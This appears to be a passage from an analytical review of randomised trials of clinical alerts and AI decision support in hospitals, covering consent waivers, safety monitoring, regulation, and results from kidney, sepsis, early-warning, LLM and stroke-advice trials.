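Control patients should keep every alarm they would have had without the trial. The team can also set an upper threshold at which clinicians always see the warning. Suppose a sepsis algorithm issues a warning at a risk of 30%, and the hospital's doctors agree that nobody should hide a risk of 80% or more. If 1,000 patients trigger the warning and 30 of them are already at 80% or more, the system shows the warning for those 30 and randomises the other 970. If a control patient reaches 80% later, the system shows the warning then, but the patient stays in the control group for the analysis. The trial therefore estimates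 the benefit of warning clinicians before the risk reaches 80%, which may be smaller than the tool's full benefit.

Researchers who read withheld recommendations during the trial may recognise an emergency, and they can't ethically ignore it. The protocol should name the doctor they must call and require them to record the call.

### Waiving consent

Most American research with patients follows a federal policy called the Common Rule. It allows an IRB to waive consent if:

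- the research poses no more than minimal risk
- researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver
- they could not practicably use data that don't identify patients, if they plan to use data that do
- the waiver does not harm patients' rights or welfare
- patients get relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has its own consent rules. *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) added a similar exception to them in December 2023. The exception is now section 50.22 in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. FDA promised guidance on which trials count as minimal risk, but IRBs were still waiting for it in 2026.

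The Yale team had a strong case that asking for consent was impracticable. A patient who learns of a kidney injury from a consent form may tell the doctor, so the form would act as an alert in the control group. Asking all patients on admission would avoid this, but about 90% of them would never develop a kidney injury.

### Is an alert "minimal risk"?

Minimal risk means that the likely harm is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. In BMJ's *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021), the lead investigator, Perry Wilson, explains that the Yale alert seemed to qualify because it only gathered facts already in the record. It also linked to suggested orders, but the team had limited these to low-risk steps such as urine tests and had left out intravenous fluids. Wilson told the medical writer Sue Coons that the IRB discussed whether an inexperienced doctor might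 react badly to the alert, but decided that widely available facts posed minimal risk.

The trial then found more deaths with the alert than without it at two of the six hospitals. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, conclude that "the assumption of minimal risk proved incorrect". This conclusion is stronger than their evidence, which they call hypothesis-generating. The two hospitals had only 13% of the patients, and the team grouped them as non-teaching hospitals after seeing the results. In the BMJ article, Wilson says only that the assumption may have been wrong in some cases, and that chance could explain the extra deaths.

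The assumption was questionable even before the results came in, because the planners hoped the alert would cut the share of patients who died, needed dialysis or got worse from 24.5% to 19.6%. An alert can only do that by changing treatment, and a change in treatment can also do harm. Restricting the suggested orders did not stop doctors from making other changes. They ordered intravenous fluid drips for 38.4% of patients with the alert and 34.8% without it, although the researchers found no sign that fluids caused the deaths.

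Supporters of waivers also argue that if a hospital may introduce an improvement for everyone without consent outside research, it may also introduce it for a random selection of patients. SC CTSI's *Waiver of Informed Consent Language*, sample wording for IRB applications, uses this argument. It makes sense if the hospital would otherwise have switched the alert on for everyone, since the trial then exposes fewer patients to any harm. But it assumes that the hospital was right to skip consent and safety checks. Wilson finds it strange that a hospital can use an alert with no real oversight but may be unable to study it rigorously. Either supervising ordinary alerts more closely or making trials easier to approve would remove that inconsistency.

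The IRB kept granting waivers but added safeguards. Coons reports that later Yale trials at first enrol patients only at teaching hospitals. An outside board reviews safety halfway through that stage, before the other hospitals join, and again after they have started. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (2023) describes a follow-up trial of alerts about drugs that can affect the kidneys. The trial again received a waiver as minimal risk, partly because asking for consent would have alerted people to the injury.

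This seems a reasonable compromise for alerts that state facts. The case for a waiver is weaker when software recommends a particular drug or dose, or when clinicians cannot easily check its reasoning.

### Telling patients afterwards

The Yale team decided not to tell patients about the trial even after it ended. Mutter and colleagues feared that an unfamiliar diagnosis would alarm patients, or that patients would wrongly blame it on poor care. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *New Report Highlights Value of Informing Participants About Research* (2025) describes the opposite view, that researchers should normally inform patients when a trial has a waiver. The Yale objections apply mainly to individual letters. A hospital could announce on a poster or in the admission papers that it is testing alerts, without revealing anyone's diagnosis.

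Clinicians are also research subjects, because the trial records how they respond to advice. A log of ignored warnings could damage a clinician's career. At Yale, researchers explained their trial at staff meetings and promised not to link data on behaviour to individual clinicians. Each alert also stated that the patient was in a randomised trial and that alerts did not appear for everyone.

### How consent changes who is studied

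CONCERN and the Penda Health trial took opposite approaches to consent. CONCERN tested an early-warning score based on nurses' records, and the IRB at each site waived consent. The waiver allowed Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues to analyse 60,893 hospital stays (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). Spending 15 minutes seeking consent for each stay would have taken staff about 15,000 hours.

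At Penda, by contrast, both clinicians and patients gave written consent. Agweyu and colleagues report that patients learned that an AI tool would assist clinicians, but not which group they were in. Children aged 12 or over had to agree, and so did their guardians.

There was good reason for caution at Penda, because an LLM can give wrong advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of an earlier period of use, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records (7.8%).

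Only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) refused to take part. The entry rules excluded far more people, including patients on planned visits, patients whose mental state prevented consent and patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral. The results therefore provide little evidence about the LLM's effect on the sickest patients, for whom the quality of its advice may matter most. Researchers also excluded 570 visits because the clinician had not consented.

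Requiring each patient's own consent can hide a benefit, as a hypothetical sepsis trial shows. Of 1,000 patients who trigger a warning, 200 are too confused to consent. If the warning is withheld, 50 of those 200 die, as do 40 of the other 800. Showing it would save ten of the confused patients and none of the others, cutting overall mortality from 9% to 8%. A trial that required each patient's own consent would enrol only the 800 and find no benefit. Asking relatives to consent would help, but they may not be available at night.

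A trial with a waiver of consent can still exclude some patients. CONCERN excluded patients who stayed less than 24 hours, because the score did not appear until then, and those with do-not-resuscitate orders.

### Research or quality improvement?

The Common Rule requires consent and IRB review only for research, which it defines as systematic work designed to produce knowledge that others can use. Quality improvement aims to improve care in one organisation and usually needs neither. Penda has done both research and quality improvement. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier quality improvement study of a tool almost identical to the one in the trial, covering about 40,000 visits.

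Publishing a quality-improvement project does not by itself make it research. But many journals ask for written confirmation that an ethics board agreed the project was not research, so the team should request it before starting. A trial that withholds advice at random, and whose results are meant to inform other hospitals, is hard to classify as anything but research.

Whether a programme is labelled research or quality improvement does not show how dangerous it is. The Yale alert would have been just as risky if the hospitals had switched it on without a trial, and they would have had no control group to reveal a problem. Wilson told Coons that, for this reason, programmes that hospitals regard as quality improvement deserve closer evaluation.

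### What a safety board sees

A data and safety monitoring board is a panel of outside experts that can compare the groups while the trial is running. The researchers usually aren't allowed to, because early results might influence how they run the trial. The board can recommend changing, pausing or ending the trial.

Boards need strict stopping rules, because early differences are often due to chance. If a board checks the results five times and stops the trial whenever a difference is significant at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of stopping a trial of a useless but harmless tool. The Yale board planned one formal comparison, at half the intended enrolment. Its guideline was to stop for benefit at a p-value of 0.001 or less, and for harm at 0.005 or less. The threshold for harm was easier to reach because continuing a harmful trial is worse than ending a helpful one early.

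These rules could not have detected the problem at Yale. The halfway analysis came before the two non-teaching hospitals had enrolled anyone, and the board's analyses did not break down results by hospital. A board should therefore see results for each site and schedule another review after new sites join.

The Penda board held an early review after the first 1,000 participants. Researchers had to report every serious adverse event to the board, the ethics committees and the sponsor within 48 hours of learning of it, and send details within five working days. The trial had no formal rules for stopping early because of benefit, since the tool only advised clinicians.

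A review after 1,000 patients can catch software faults, problems with consent or a single alarming case, but not a moderate rise in deaths. At the rate seen in the full trial, only about three of the first 1,000 patients would have died or gone to hospital. Even if the LLM doubled the risk, the board would probably have seen a difference of only one or two patients.

Stopping rules can also cover the software's accuracy. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) argues that protocols should state in advance what will happen, such as restricting the model's use, if it performs worse for some patients.

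### Was the advice to blame?

At Penda, the research assistants also used their follow-up calls to look for possible harm. A study doctor reviewed each suspected case with the principal investigator, and the panel of family doctors then decided whether the tool was responsible. The trial had 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and the reviewers attributed none to the LLM.

Such a review works best when advice leads to an obvious error, such as a tenfold overdose. Reviewers need to know what advice appeared, whether it was wrong given the facts available then, and whether the clinician followed it. They also have to judge what the clinician would have done without the advice, which nobody can know for a single patient. Harm is even harder to trace if the software fails to warn and the clinician, reassured, waits too long to act.

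The Yale team reviewed every death at the two non-teaching hospitals and found no shared cause. Patients had died of heart failure, cancer and sepsis, which are all common causes of death in hospitals. Wilson told Coons that this should not have been surprising. If the alert had saved lives, it would probably have done so by changing care in different ways for different patients, and it could do harm in the same way.

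A finding that no individual death was related to the advice is therefore weak evidence of safety. Comparing the groups can reveal harm that has no single cause, but only if enough events occur. The Penda trial had too few events for this.

### American rules in late 2026

The rules for testing software depend partly on whether it counts as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. To qualify, the software must:

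- not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing
- display or analyse medical information
- support a health professional's decision about a patient
- let the professional check the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

FDA issued its current interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026, replacing its 2022 version. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that FDA will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

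According to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that estimates future heart risk from established clinical data can be exempt from device regulation, but software that predicts an imminent event is still regulated as a device. By the same reasoning, software that warns of sepsis in the next few hours would be a device.

If the software is a device that FDA has not authorised for the use being tested, the trial falls under the rules for investigational devices. If the device poses a "significant risk", the sponsor needs approval from both FDA and an IRB. Otherwise, the sponsor needs only IRB approval but still has some duties, such as monitoring and record-keeping. "Nonsignificant risk" is a different test from "minimal risk", so a trial may need patients' consent even if it needs no application to FDA.

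IRBs therefore have to examine what the software does. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the commercial review board Univo IRB, says that IRBs should no longer accept a sponsor's bare statement that its product is not a device. IRBs also have less advice from FDA on evidence, because the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

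### Europe, the UK and Kenya

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers most software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat individual patients. This software needs a CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements, before it can be sold. A trial of unmarked software generally needs ethical review and informed consent from each patient or a legal representative. The regulation allows exceptions for emergencies but has no general waiver for minimal risk, so a trial like CONCERN would be difficult to run with an unmarked tool. Testing a marked tool for its intended purpose is easier, and national research law then matters more. Older software sold under the previous rules generally has until the end of 2028 to comply with the regulation.

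The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but these do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date covers uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage. The later one covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks, which include many medical devices. The Act exempts research before a product reaches the market, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

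The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, treats software as a medical device if the manufacturer intends it to help diagnose, monitor or treat patients. The manufacturer must notify the MHRA before a clinical investigation of a device without a conformity mark, and a research ethics committee must also approve the study. In England and Wales, researchers who want to use confidential patient records without consent usually need separate legal approval. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

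Kenya's device regulator decided that Penda's tool fell outside its remit, but the trial still needed approval from an ethics committee, two county governments and the national science commission.

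## What have trials of hospital alerts and early-warning scores found?

At least six randomised trials have tested alerts for acute kidney injury. These alerts use a fixed rule, not machine learning. The record system compares each new result for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, with the patient's earlier results. It sends an alert if the level has risen by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times its lowest value in the past week. The trials therefore test whether it helps to tell doctors a simple fact already in the record.

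### Kidney alerts

The first trial, at the University of Pennsylvania, assigned 1,201 patients to an alert and 1,192 to usual care. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review, reports no difference between the groups in a combined measure of kidney function, dialysis and death. The alert also didn't lead doctors to consult kidney specialists more often, prescribe fewer drugs that can harm the kidneys, or repeat the blood test more often.

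ELAIA-1, the Yale trial of 6,030 patients, used a more insistent alert. It popped up whenever a doctor or other prescriber opened the patient's chart, and kept returning until they agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis. It typically reached seven people per patient. Wilson and colleagues found small changes in care, such as doctors ordering a urine test within a day for 17.0% of patients with the alert and 14.9% without it. The main outcome, death, dialysis or worsening kidney injury within 14 days, occurred in 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% without it (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The confidence interval rules out the one-fifth reduction the planners had hoped for.

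Overall, 8.9% of patients died in each group, but the results differed by type of hospital. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with the alert died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without it (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, 7.9% of patients with the alert died, compared with 9.0% without it. If the alert caused deaths at the non-teaching hospitals, it may also have prevented some at the teaching hospitals.

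The difference at the non-teaching hospitals could still be due to chance. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the alert had no effect there (p = 0.003), but the researchers chose this grouping after seeing the results, and there are 31 ways to divide six hospitals into two groups. They had planned to test whether the alert's effect on the main outcome varied among the six hospitals, and that test gave much weaker evidence (p = 0.05).

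Wilson and colleagues point out that 8.6% of the control group died, the same rate as at these hospitals two years before the trial. This suggests that the control group's death rate was not unusually low by chance, but the alert group's may still have been high by chance. The alert patients were also somewhat sicker to begin with, and adjusting for this reduced their excess risk of death from 82% to 58% (interval 8% to 131%). The researchers looked for a cause in drugs, specialist visits, the seniority of the person alerted and the number of other alerts, and found none. Chance and sicker patients seem a likelier explanation than harm from the alerts, but only another trial at non-teaching hospitals could determine which is right.

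The next Yale trial, ELAIA-2, tested an alert that prompted doctors to stop specific drugs. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* describes 5,060 patients with kidney injury who were taking at least one of three kinds: anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, certain blood pressure drugs, and acid suppressants. Within a day, doctors had stopped at least one of these drugs for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% without it. Death, dialysis or worsening kidney injury followed in 23.1% of patients with the alert and 25.3% without it (relative risk 0.92, interval 0.83 to 1.01). The alert may well have had a modest benefit, but the interval also includes no effect.

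The results for each drug help explain why the effect was small. Guidelines are clearest about stopping the painkillers, but doctors already did so for 79% of control patients, leaving few prescriptions for the alert to change. The alert had more effect on the blood pressure drugs, raising the share stopped from 62% to 71%, but those patients did no better.

Only patients on acid suppressants seemed to benefit: 27% had a bad outcome with the alert, compared with 31% without it. Stopping the drug can hardly explain this difference. The alert led doctors to stop it for about five more patients per 100, so stopping it would have had to protect four of every five of those patients to account for the roughly four fewer bad outcomes per 100. In the trial's own analysis, stopping the drug accounted for only about 11% of the benefit. The rest must come from other changes in care or from chance.

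A trial in Nanjing, China, tested whether a larger change in care would help. The system sent doctors up to three text messages per patient, with general advice such as improving the circulation and stopping unnecessary drugs that harm the kidneys. Li and colleagues report that doctors did much more than in the control group:

| | With the alert | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| New intravenous fluids within 2 days | 82.6% | 61.8% |
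| Urine test within 2 days | 36.2% | 13.0% |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers within 3 days | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| Dialysis in hospital | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Death in hospital | 19.9% | 17.7% |

Kidney function over the following week was almost the same in both groups, and chance could explain the differences in dialysis and deaths. This is stronger evidence against kidney alerts than ELAIA-1, because doctors clearly acted on the messages. One weakness is that the researchers later removed more than half of the 4,536 randomised patients, because the system could not apply all the entry rules. Patients stayed in the analysis only if their alert had arrived in time, which is hard to judge fairly for patients whose doctors got no alert.

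Chen and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of kidney alerts combined 13 studies, six of them randomised. Mortality was 4% lower with alerts, but this could be due to chance (relative risk 0.96, interval 0.89 to 1.03). Dialysis was 16% more common with alerts, which could mean that alerts cause harm or that specialists recognise the need for dialysis more often. The reviewers rated the certainty of the dialysis finding as very low.

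Chen and colleagues also found that kidney injury worsened less often with alerts, particularly those that came with advice on care. The comparison between alerts with and without advice is limited, because only one of the five studies that measured worsening, ELAIA-1, tested an alert without advice. Two of the four studies with advice were not randomised, and most of the benefit came from those two. In ELAIA-2 and the Nanjing trial, worsening was only about 5% less common with the alert, and chance could explain both results. A British stepped-wedge trial covering 24,059 episodes of kidney injury combined alerts with a care checklist and staff training. Wilson and colleagues note that this combination shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths.

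### CONCERN

The CONCERN trial reported a far larger benefit than any kidney trial. Its algorithm searches nurses' records for signs that the nurses are worried. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who measures a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward requires it only every six. Another nurse might hold back a drug that slows the heart because the patient's pulse has fallen from its usual 90 to about 60. Every hour, the algorithm uses the past 24 hours of records to update a coloured icon.

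The trial ran for a year at each of two American health systems, between October 2020 and October 2022. Rossetti and colleagues randomised 74 units in four hospitals, half to display the icon and half to usual care, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. The hazard ratio in the table compares the rates of events in the two groups, so a ratio below 1 means events were rarer with the display.

| First event in the stay | Display (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
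|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093 to 1.426) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861 to 0.993) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 (0.658 to 1.080) |
| Discharge alive | 30,754 | 25,521 | 1.107 (1.089 to 1.126) |

The risk of death was 35.6% lower with the display. NEJM Journal Watch gives the risk as 0.55% with the display and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death per 250 stays. Hospital stays were also shorter, although the published figures are inconsistent. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) reports an 11.2% reduction but also a ratio of 0.91, which would be a 9% reduction. The average stays, 6.6 days with the display and 7.2 days without it, fit the 9% figure better.

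Liu, writing for the website JournalFeed, concluded that the system "works, and saves lives". In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, called the findings enormous. But she cautioned that charting varies between units and between nurses on the same unit, and that busy nurses may record measurements late. She also asked whether the patients who moved to intensive care early would ever have needed rescuing.

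The way the researchers counted deaths raises more serious doubts. The five numbers in each column of the table add up to the number of stays, so each stay appears only once, under whatever happened first. A patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later would appear in the table as a transfer, not a death.

This could make a useless display look beneficial. Suppose ten patients in each group die whatever the doctors do. With usual care, two of them first have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, so the researchers count only the other eight deaths. With the display, worried doctors transfer five of them, so the researchers count only five. Deaths seem to have fallen by 38%, although ten patients died in each group.

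Many deaths may have gone uncounted. Sepsis, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer was the first event in 2,089 stays with the display and 2,083 with usual care. If one in ten of these patients later died, the display group would have about 209 uncounted deaths, more than the 181 that were counted.

Even so, the extra transfers alone probably don't explain the result. The adjusted ratios imply that the display group had about 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than it would have had with usual care. Relabelling could explain the whole difference only if nearly all of the extra transferred patients later died. The transfers also can't easily explain a real benefit of this size, because nearly every extra transfer would have had to save a life. If the benefit is real, most of it would have to come from better care that the trial did not measure.

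Movement between units can also distort the comparison, because Rossetti and colleagues assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. A patient could deteriorate on a ward with the display and die in an intensive care unit without it, and the death could be counted in the usual-care group. An intention-to-treat analysis would have kept patients in the group of the unit they first entered.

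Randomization also assigned 12 of the 21 intensive care units, which treat the sickest patients, to usual care. The analysis adjusted for whether a patient was in intensive care, but not for differences between units. If one usual-care unit took many of the covid-19 patients, for example, the adjustment would not fully correct for that. Usual-care patients also had slightly more long-term illnesses, although adjusting for these and other characteristics barely changed the hazard ratio for death.

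The researchers originally planned to compare trends in each unit, using data from the six months before the trial. Rossetti explains that they dropped this analysis because too many patients moved. The original plan also included analyses of individual stays, so the change was not simply a search for a better result. But the researchers could have used the earlier data to check whether death rates already differed between the two sets of units.

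The confidence interval also looks too narrow. Rossetti and colleagues write that all their analyses allowed for clustering. But if the 446 deaths were independent, the standard error of the log hazard ratio would be about √(1/181 + 1/265), or 0.096, giving an interval of 0.533 to 0.778, almost exactly the one they report. With about 820 stays per unit, an intracluster correlation of just 0.002 would give a design effect of about 2.6 and widen the interval to roughly 0.47 to 0.88. The result would still favour the display.

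CONCERN may well have prevented some deaths, but the true reduction is probably smaller than 36%. The best check would count every death in hospital and assign it to the unit where the patient first entered the trial. Rossetti and colleagues have promised to share their data on request, so other researchers could do this.

Other early-warning scores have rarely done as well in randomised trials. Many hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives points for abnormal vital signs. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a review of 20 studies, found that only the uncontrolled before-and-after studies suggested fewer deaths, while the one cluster-randomised trial did not. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* found no clear reduction in unplanned intensive care admissions in the randomised evidence.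 CoMET, the Virginia trial of risk displays, also found no benefit.

Sending warnings straight to an emergency team does not always help. In a 2014 trial discussed by Nadler, a hospital's rapid response team received automated warnings about deteriorating patients, but these did not improve on the team's existing service. Transfers to intensive care and deaths were so rare that only 15% of warnings preceded a transfer and 10% a death.

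### Sepsis alerts

Doctors can treat the infection behind sepsis, so an earlier warning has a clearer way to help. In a trial at one American emergency department, an algorithm flagged possible sepsis in the record and notified a pharmacist. Taj and colleagues report that, among 598 patients, those in the flag group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours in the control group. Over 28 days, they also spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5. This is one of the few randomised results in which both care and patient outcomes improved. But it comes from a single hospital, and the trial can't separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist, who may have had the drugs ready sooner.

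A Thai trial randomised shifts in an emergency department to use or not use a machine-learning alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival when the alert was used, compared with about 60% when it wasn't. By three hours, the difference had shrunk to about 5.5 percentage points, so some of the patients treated within an hour because of the alert would have got antibiotics within three hours without it. Neither this trial nor the American one showed fewer deaths.

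SCREEN, the stepped-wedge trial on 45 hospital wards, was much larger, with about 60,000 patients. Hospitals had already widely adopted electronic sepsis alerts when the trial took place, according to Critical Care Reviews. The trial's alert fired when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Arabi and colleagues reported in JAMA in March 2025 that deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower when the alert was displayed (adjusted relative risk 0.85, interval 0.77 to 0.93). The wards started displaying the alert in random order, but the trial ran from late 2019 to mid-2021, when covid-19 was changing hospital death rates rapidly. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well the analysis adjusted for time.

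### Why TREWS does not answer the question

People often cite the main study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), by Adams and colleagues in 2022, as proof that sepsis algorithms save lives. TREWS is a machine-learning tool from Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it replaced a fixed-rule alert at one hospital. The 2022 study monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the tool had flagged before they got antibiotics.

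All of these patients had an alert displayed. The researchers compared those whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours with those whose alert was not. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (interval 1.7 to 5.1).

The alert was shown for every patient in the study (Z = 1), so there is no group from which to estimate deaths with the alert hidden. The study compares patients according to how clinicians responded, and clinicians respond sooner when the diagnosis is obvious or the department is quiet.

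Suppose an alert has no effect. It flags 100 patients with obvious sepsis, of whom 5% die, and 100 with a confusing illness, of whom 15% die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 30 of the confusing ones. Mortality is 7.7% after prompt confirmation and 12.8% after late or no confirmation, so the alert seems to prevent about five deaths per 100 patients. Adjusting for age and vital signs helps only if they capture what made the cases confusing.

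Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, used real records from two health systems to show that an alert nobody saw can appear to reduce deaths. They simulated an alert at a random time after arrival. They put 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 millimole per litre, which can be normal, into a "study" group. Doctors often order this blood test when they suspect sepsis. All other patients with sepsis became "controls". Mortality was 3.3% in the study group and 6.4% in the control group at one health system, and 3.6% and 5.1% at the other. The difference disappeared when they adjusted for whether doctors had ordered the lactate test.

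This shows that such a comparison can produce a false benefit, but not that it did so for TREWS. The two groups the critics compared differed from each other much more than the two in the TREWS study. At one health system, 82% of the study group and 12% of the controls had high lactate (above 2), counting untested patients as not high. In the TREWS study, the figures were 75% and 61%. The critics also had an interest in the matter, because Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded the company Healcisio, and Shashikumar co-wrote the San Diego study of COMPOSER, another sepsis algorithm.

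Their main objection is still correct. Taj and colleagues rated the TREWS study at serious risk of bias, but *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* still described it in 2026 as a trial that showed reduced mortality. TREWS may save lives, but finding out would require hiding its alert for a random group of patients or wards.

### What separates the positive results from the null ones?

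An alert probably has a better chance of helping when doctors have an effective treatment that they would otherwise give too late. The table compares the randomised trials on this and two other possible explanations. It includes the trial of warnings about high-risk heart tracings, in which 3.6% of patients died within 90 days with the alert and 4.3% without it (*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*).

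| Trial | Machine learning? | Form of the advice | Effective treatment? | Patients did better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four kidney alert trials | No | Pop-up or message | Little beyond supportive care | No clear benefit |
| SCREEN | No | Alert to the ward team | Yes, for sepsis | Fewer deaths |
| American sepsis flag | Yes | Flag and pharmacist | Yes, for sepsis | More days out of hospital |
| Thai sepsis alert | Yes | Alert to emergency staff | Yes, for sepsis | Faster antibiotics, no fewer deaths shown |
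| CONCERN | Yes | Icon | Depends on the cause | Fewer deaths, with doubts about the count |
| CoMET | Yes | Display and ward rounds | Depends on the cause | No |
| Heart tracing alert | Yes | Warning to doctors | Depends on the cause | Fewer deaths |

Machine learning does not explain the pattern, since SCREEN's simple rule did well and CoMET's more complex algorithm did not. The form of the advice does not explain it either, because CONCERN and CoMET both displayed a risk without requiring a response, yet had different results. Having someone responsible for acting on an alert may matter. In a programme at 19 American hospitals, nurses reviewed the scores remotely, and mortality after an alert was 16% lower than at hospitals that had not yet started. But this comparison was not randomised, as Taj and colleagues note, and the 2014 trial with a rapid response team found no benefit.

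The treatment explanation fits the kidney and sepsis trials best. The Nanjing result is particularly informative because doctors did far more for their patients but had no treatment that reliably reverses kidney injury. The treatment explanation also explains why the painkiller alert in ELAIA-2 achieved little, since most doctors were already doing the right thing.

This pattern is tentative because it rests on about ten trials that differed in their patients, hospitals, outcomes and staff, and explanations are easy to find once the results are known. For three of the trials in the table, the treatment explanation makes no clear prediction. The heart tracing result only just excludes no effect (hazard ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.99), and the estimates from CONCERN and SCREEN depend on difficult adjustments. A large trial that randomised patients at their first sepsis trigger and counted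 every death would test the explanation much better.

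## What have trials of diagnostic and treatment advice found, including advice from language models?

Some tools suggest a diagnosis or treatment, rather than only alerting clinicians that a patient may be in danger. One of the largest trials of such advice, GOLDEN BRIDGE II, studied patients who had just had an ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. These patients may have another stroke within weeks, and drugs that prevent clots or lower cholesterol reduce the risk.

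### Stroke advice at 77 Chinese hospitals

*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports on 38 hospitals randomised to use the system and 39 randomised to usual care. The system marked the damaged area on the patient's brain scan, suggested the likely cause of the stroke and recommended treatment based on guidelines. The cause matters because a clot from an irregularly beating heart calls for a different drug than a narrowed artery in the neck. The hospitals enrolled 21,603 patients between January 2021 and June 2023. The main outcome was a new vascular event (another stroke, a heart attack or death from a vascular cause) within three months.

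| | With the system | Usual care | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vascular event within 3 months | 320 of 11,054 (2.9%) | 416 of 10,549 (3.9%) | Hazard ratio 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| New vascular event within 12 months | 440 (4.0%) | 576 (5.5%) | Hazard ratio 0.73 (0.56 to 0.95) |
| Recommended care delivered | 91.4% | 89.8% | Odds ratio 1.21 (1.17 to 1.26) |

The groups did not differ significantly in disability, deaths or bleeding, which is a side effect of drugs that prevent clots.

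The interval for the main outcome seems to allow properly for clustering, unlike the one in the CONCERN trial. If the 736 events had been independent, this interval would have run from about 0.64 to 0.86. The published interval is wider, which implies a design effect of about 2.6.

### Can better care explain the result?

The researchers scored care on 13 measures, eight at the start of the hospital stay and five at discharge, according to NeuroNews' *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months*. They counted each measure only for eligible patients. Hospitals with the system delivered 91.4% of this care, and hospitals without it delivered 89.8%. That difference is small compared with the 26% fall in vascular events.

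On average, 7.6 measures applied to each patient, so the rise of 1.6 percentage points amounts to about 124 extra items of care per 1,000 patients. There were also about ten fewer vascular events per 1,000 patients. For the extra care to explain that drop, one in every 12 extra items would have had to prevent an event within three months. That is implausible, because only 39 of every 1,000 patients in usual care had an event. Among 124 typical patients there would be about five events, so the extra care could prevent at most five, or two or three if it halved each patient's risk.

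If the extra care halved the risk of the patients who received it, their average risk would have had to be unusually high, about 17%, to account for the whole difference. More likely, the true effect is smaller than 26%, or some of the benefit came from care that the 13 measures didn't cover. The interval extends to a 7% reduction, or about three fewer events per 1,000, which the recorded improvement could almost explain.

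Measures of this kind can easily miss the choice of drug. If a measure records only whether the patient got an anti-clotting drug, replacing one drug with a more effective pair doesn't change the score. News Minimalist's *AI decision support reduces stroke patients' subsequent vascular events* (2024), a summary of a conference report, lists such pairs among the prescriptions that became more common, but gives no figures.

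Physicians at the hospitals with the system also received training, according to BMJ Group, and NeurologyLive reports that neurologists there used the system intensively for two weeks before enrolling any patients. Programmes without AI can also change stroke care. *Strategies for specialty training of healthcare professionals in low-resource settings* describes a trial in Brazil, Argentina and Peru in which some hospitals got training, checklists, reminders and feedback. Eligible patients there received 73.5% of recommended therapies, compared with 58.7% at the other hospitals. So the training may account for some of the benefit in China.

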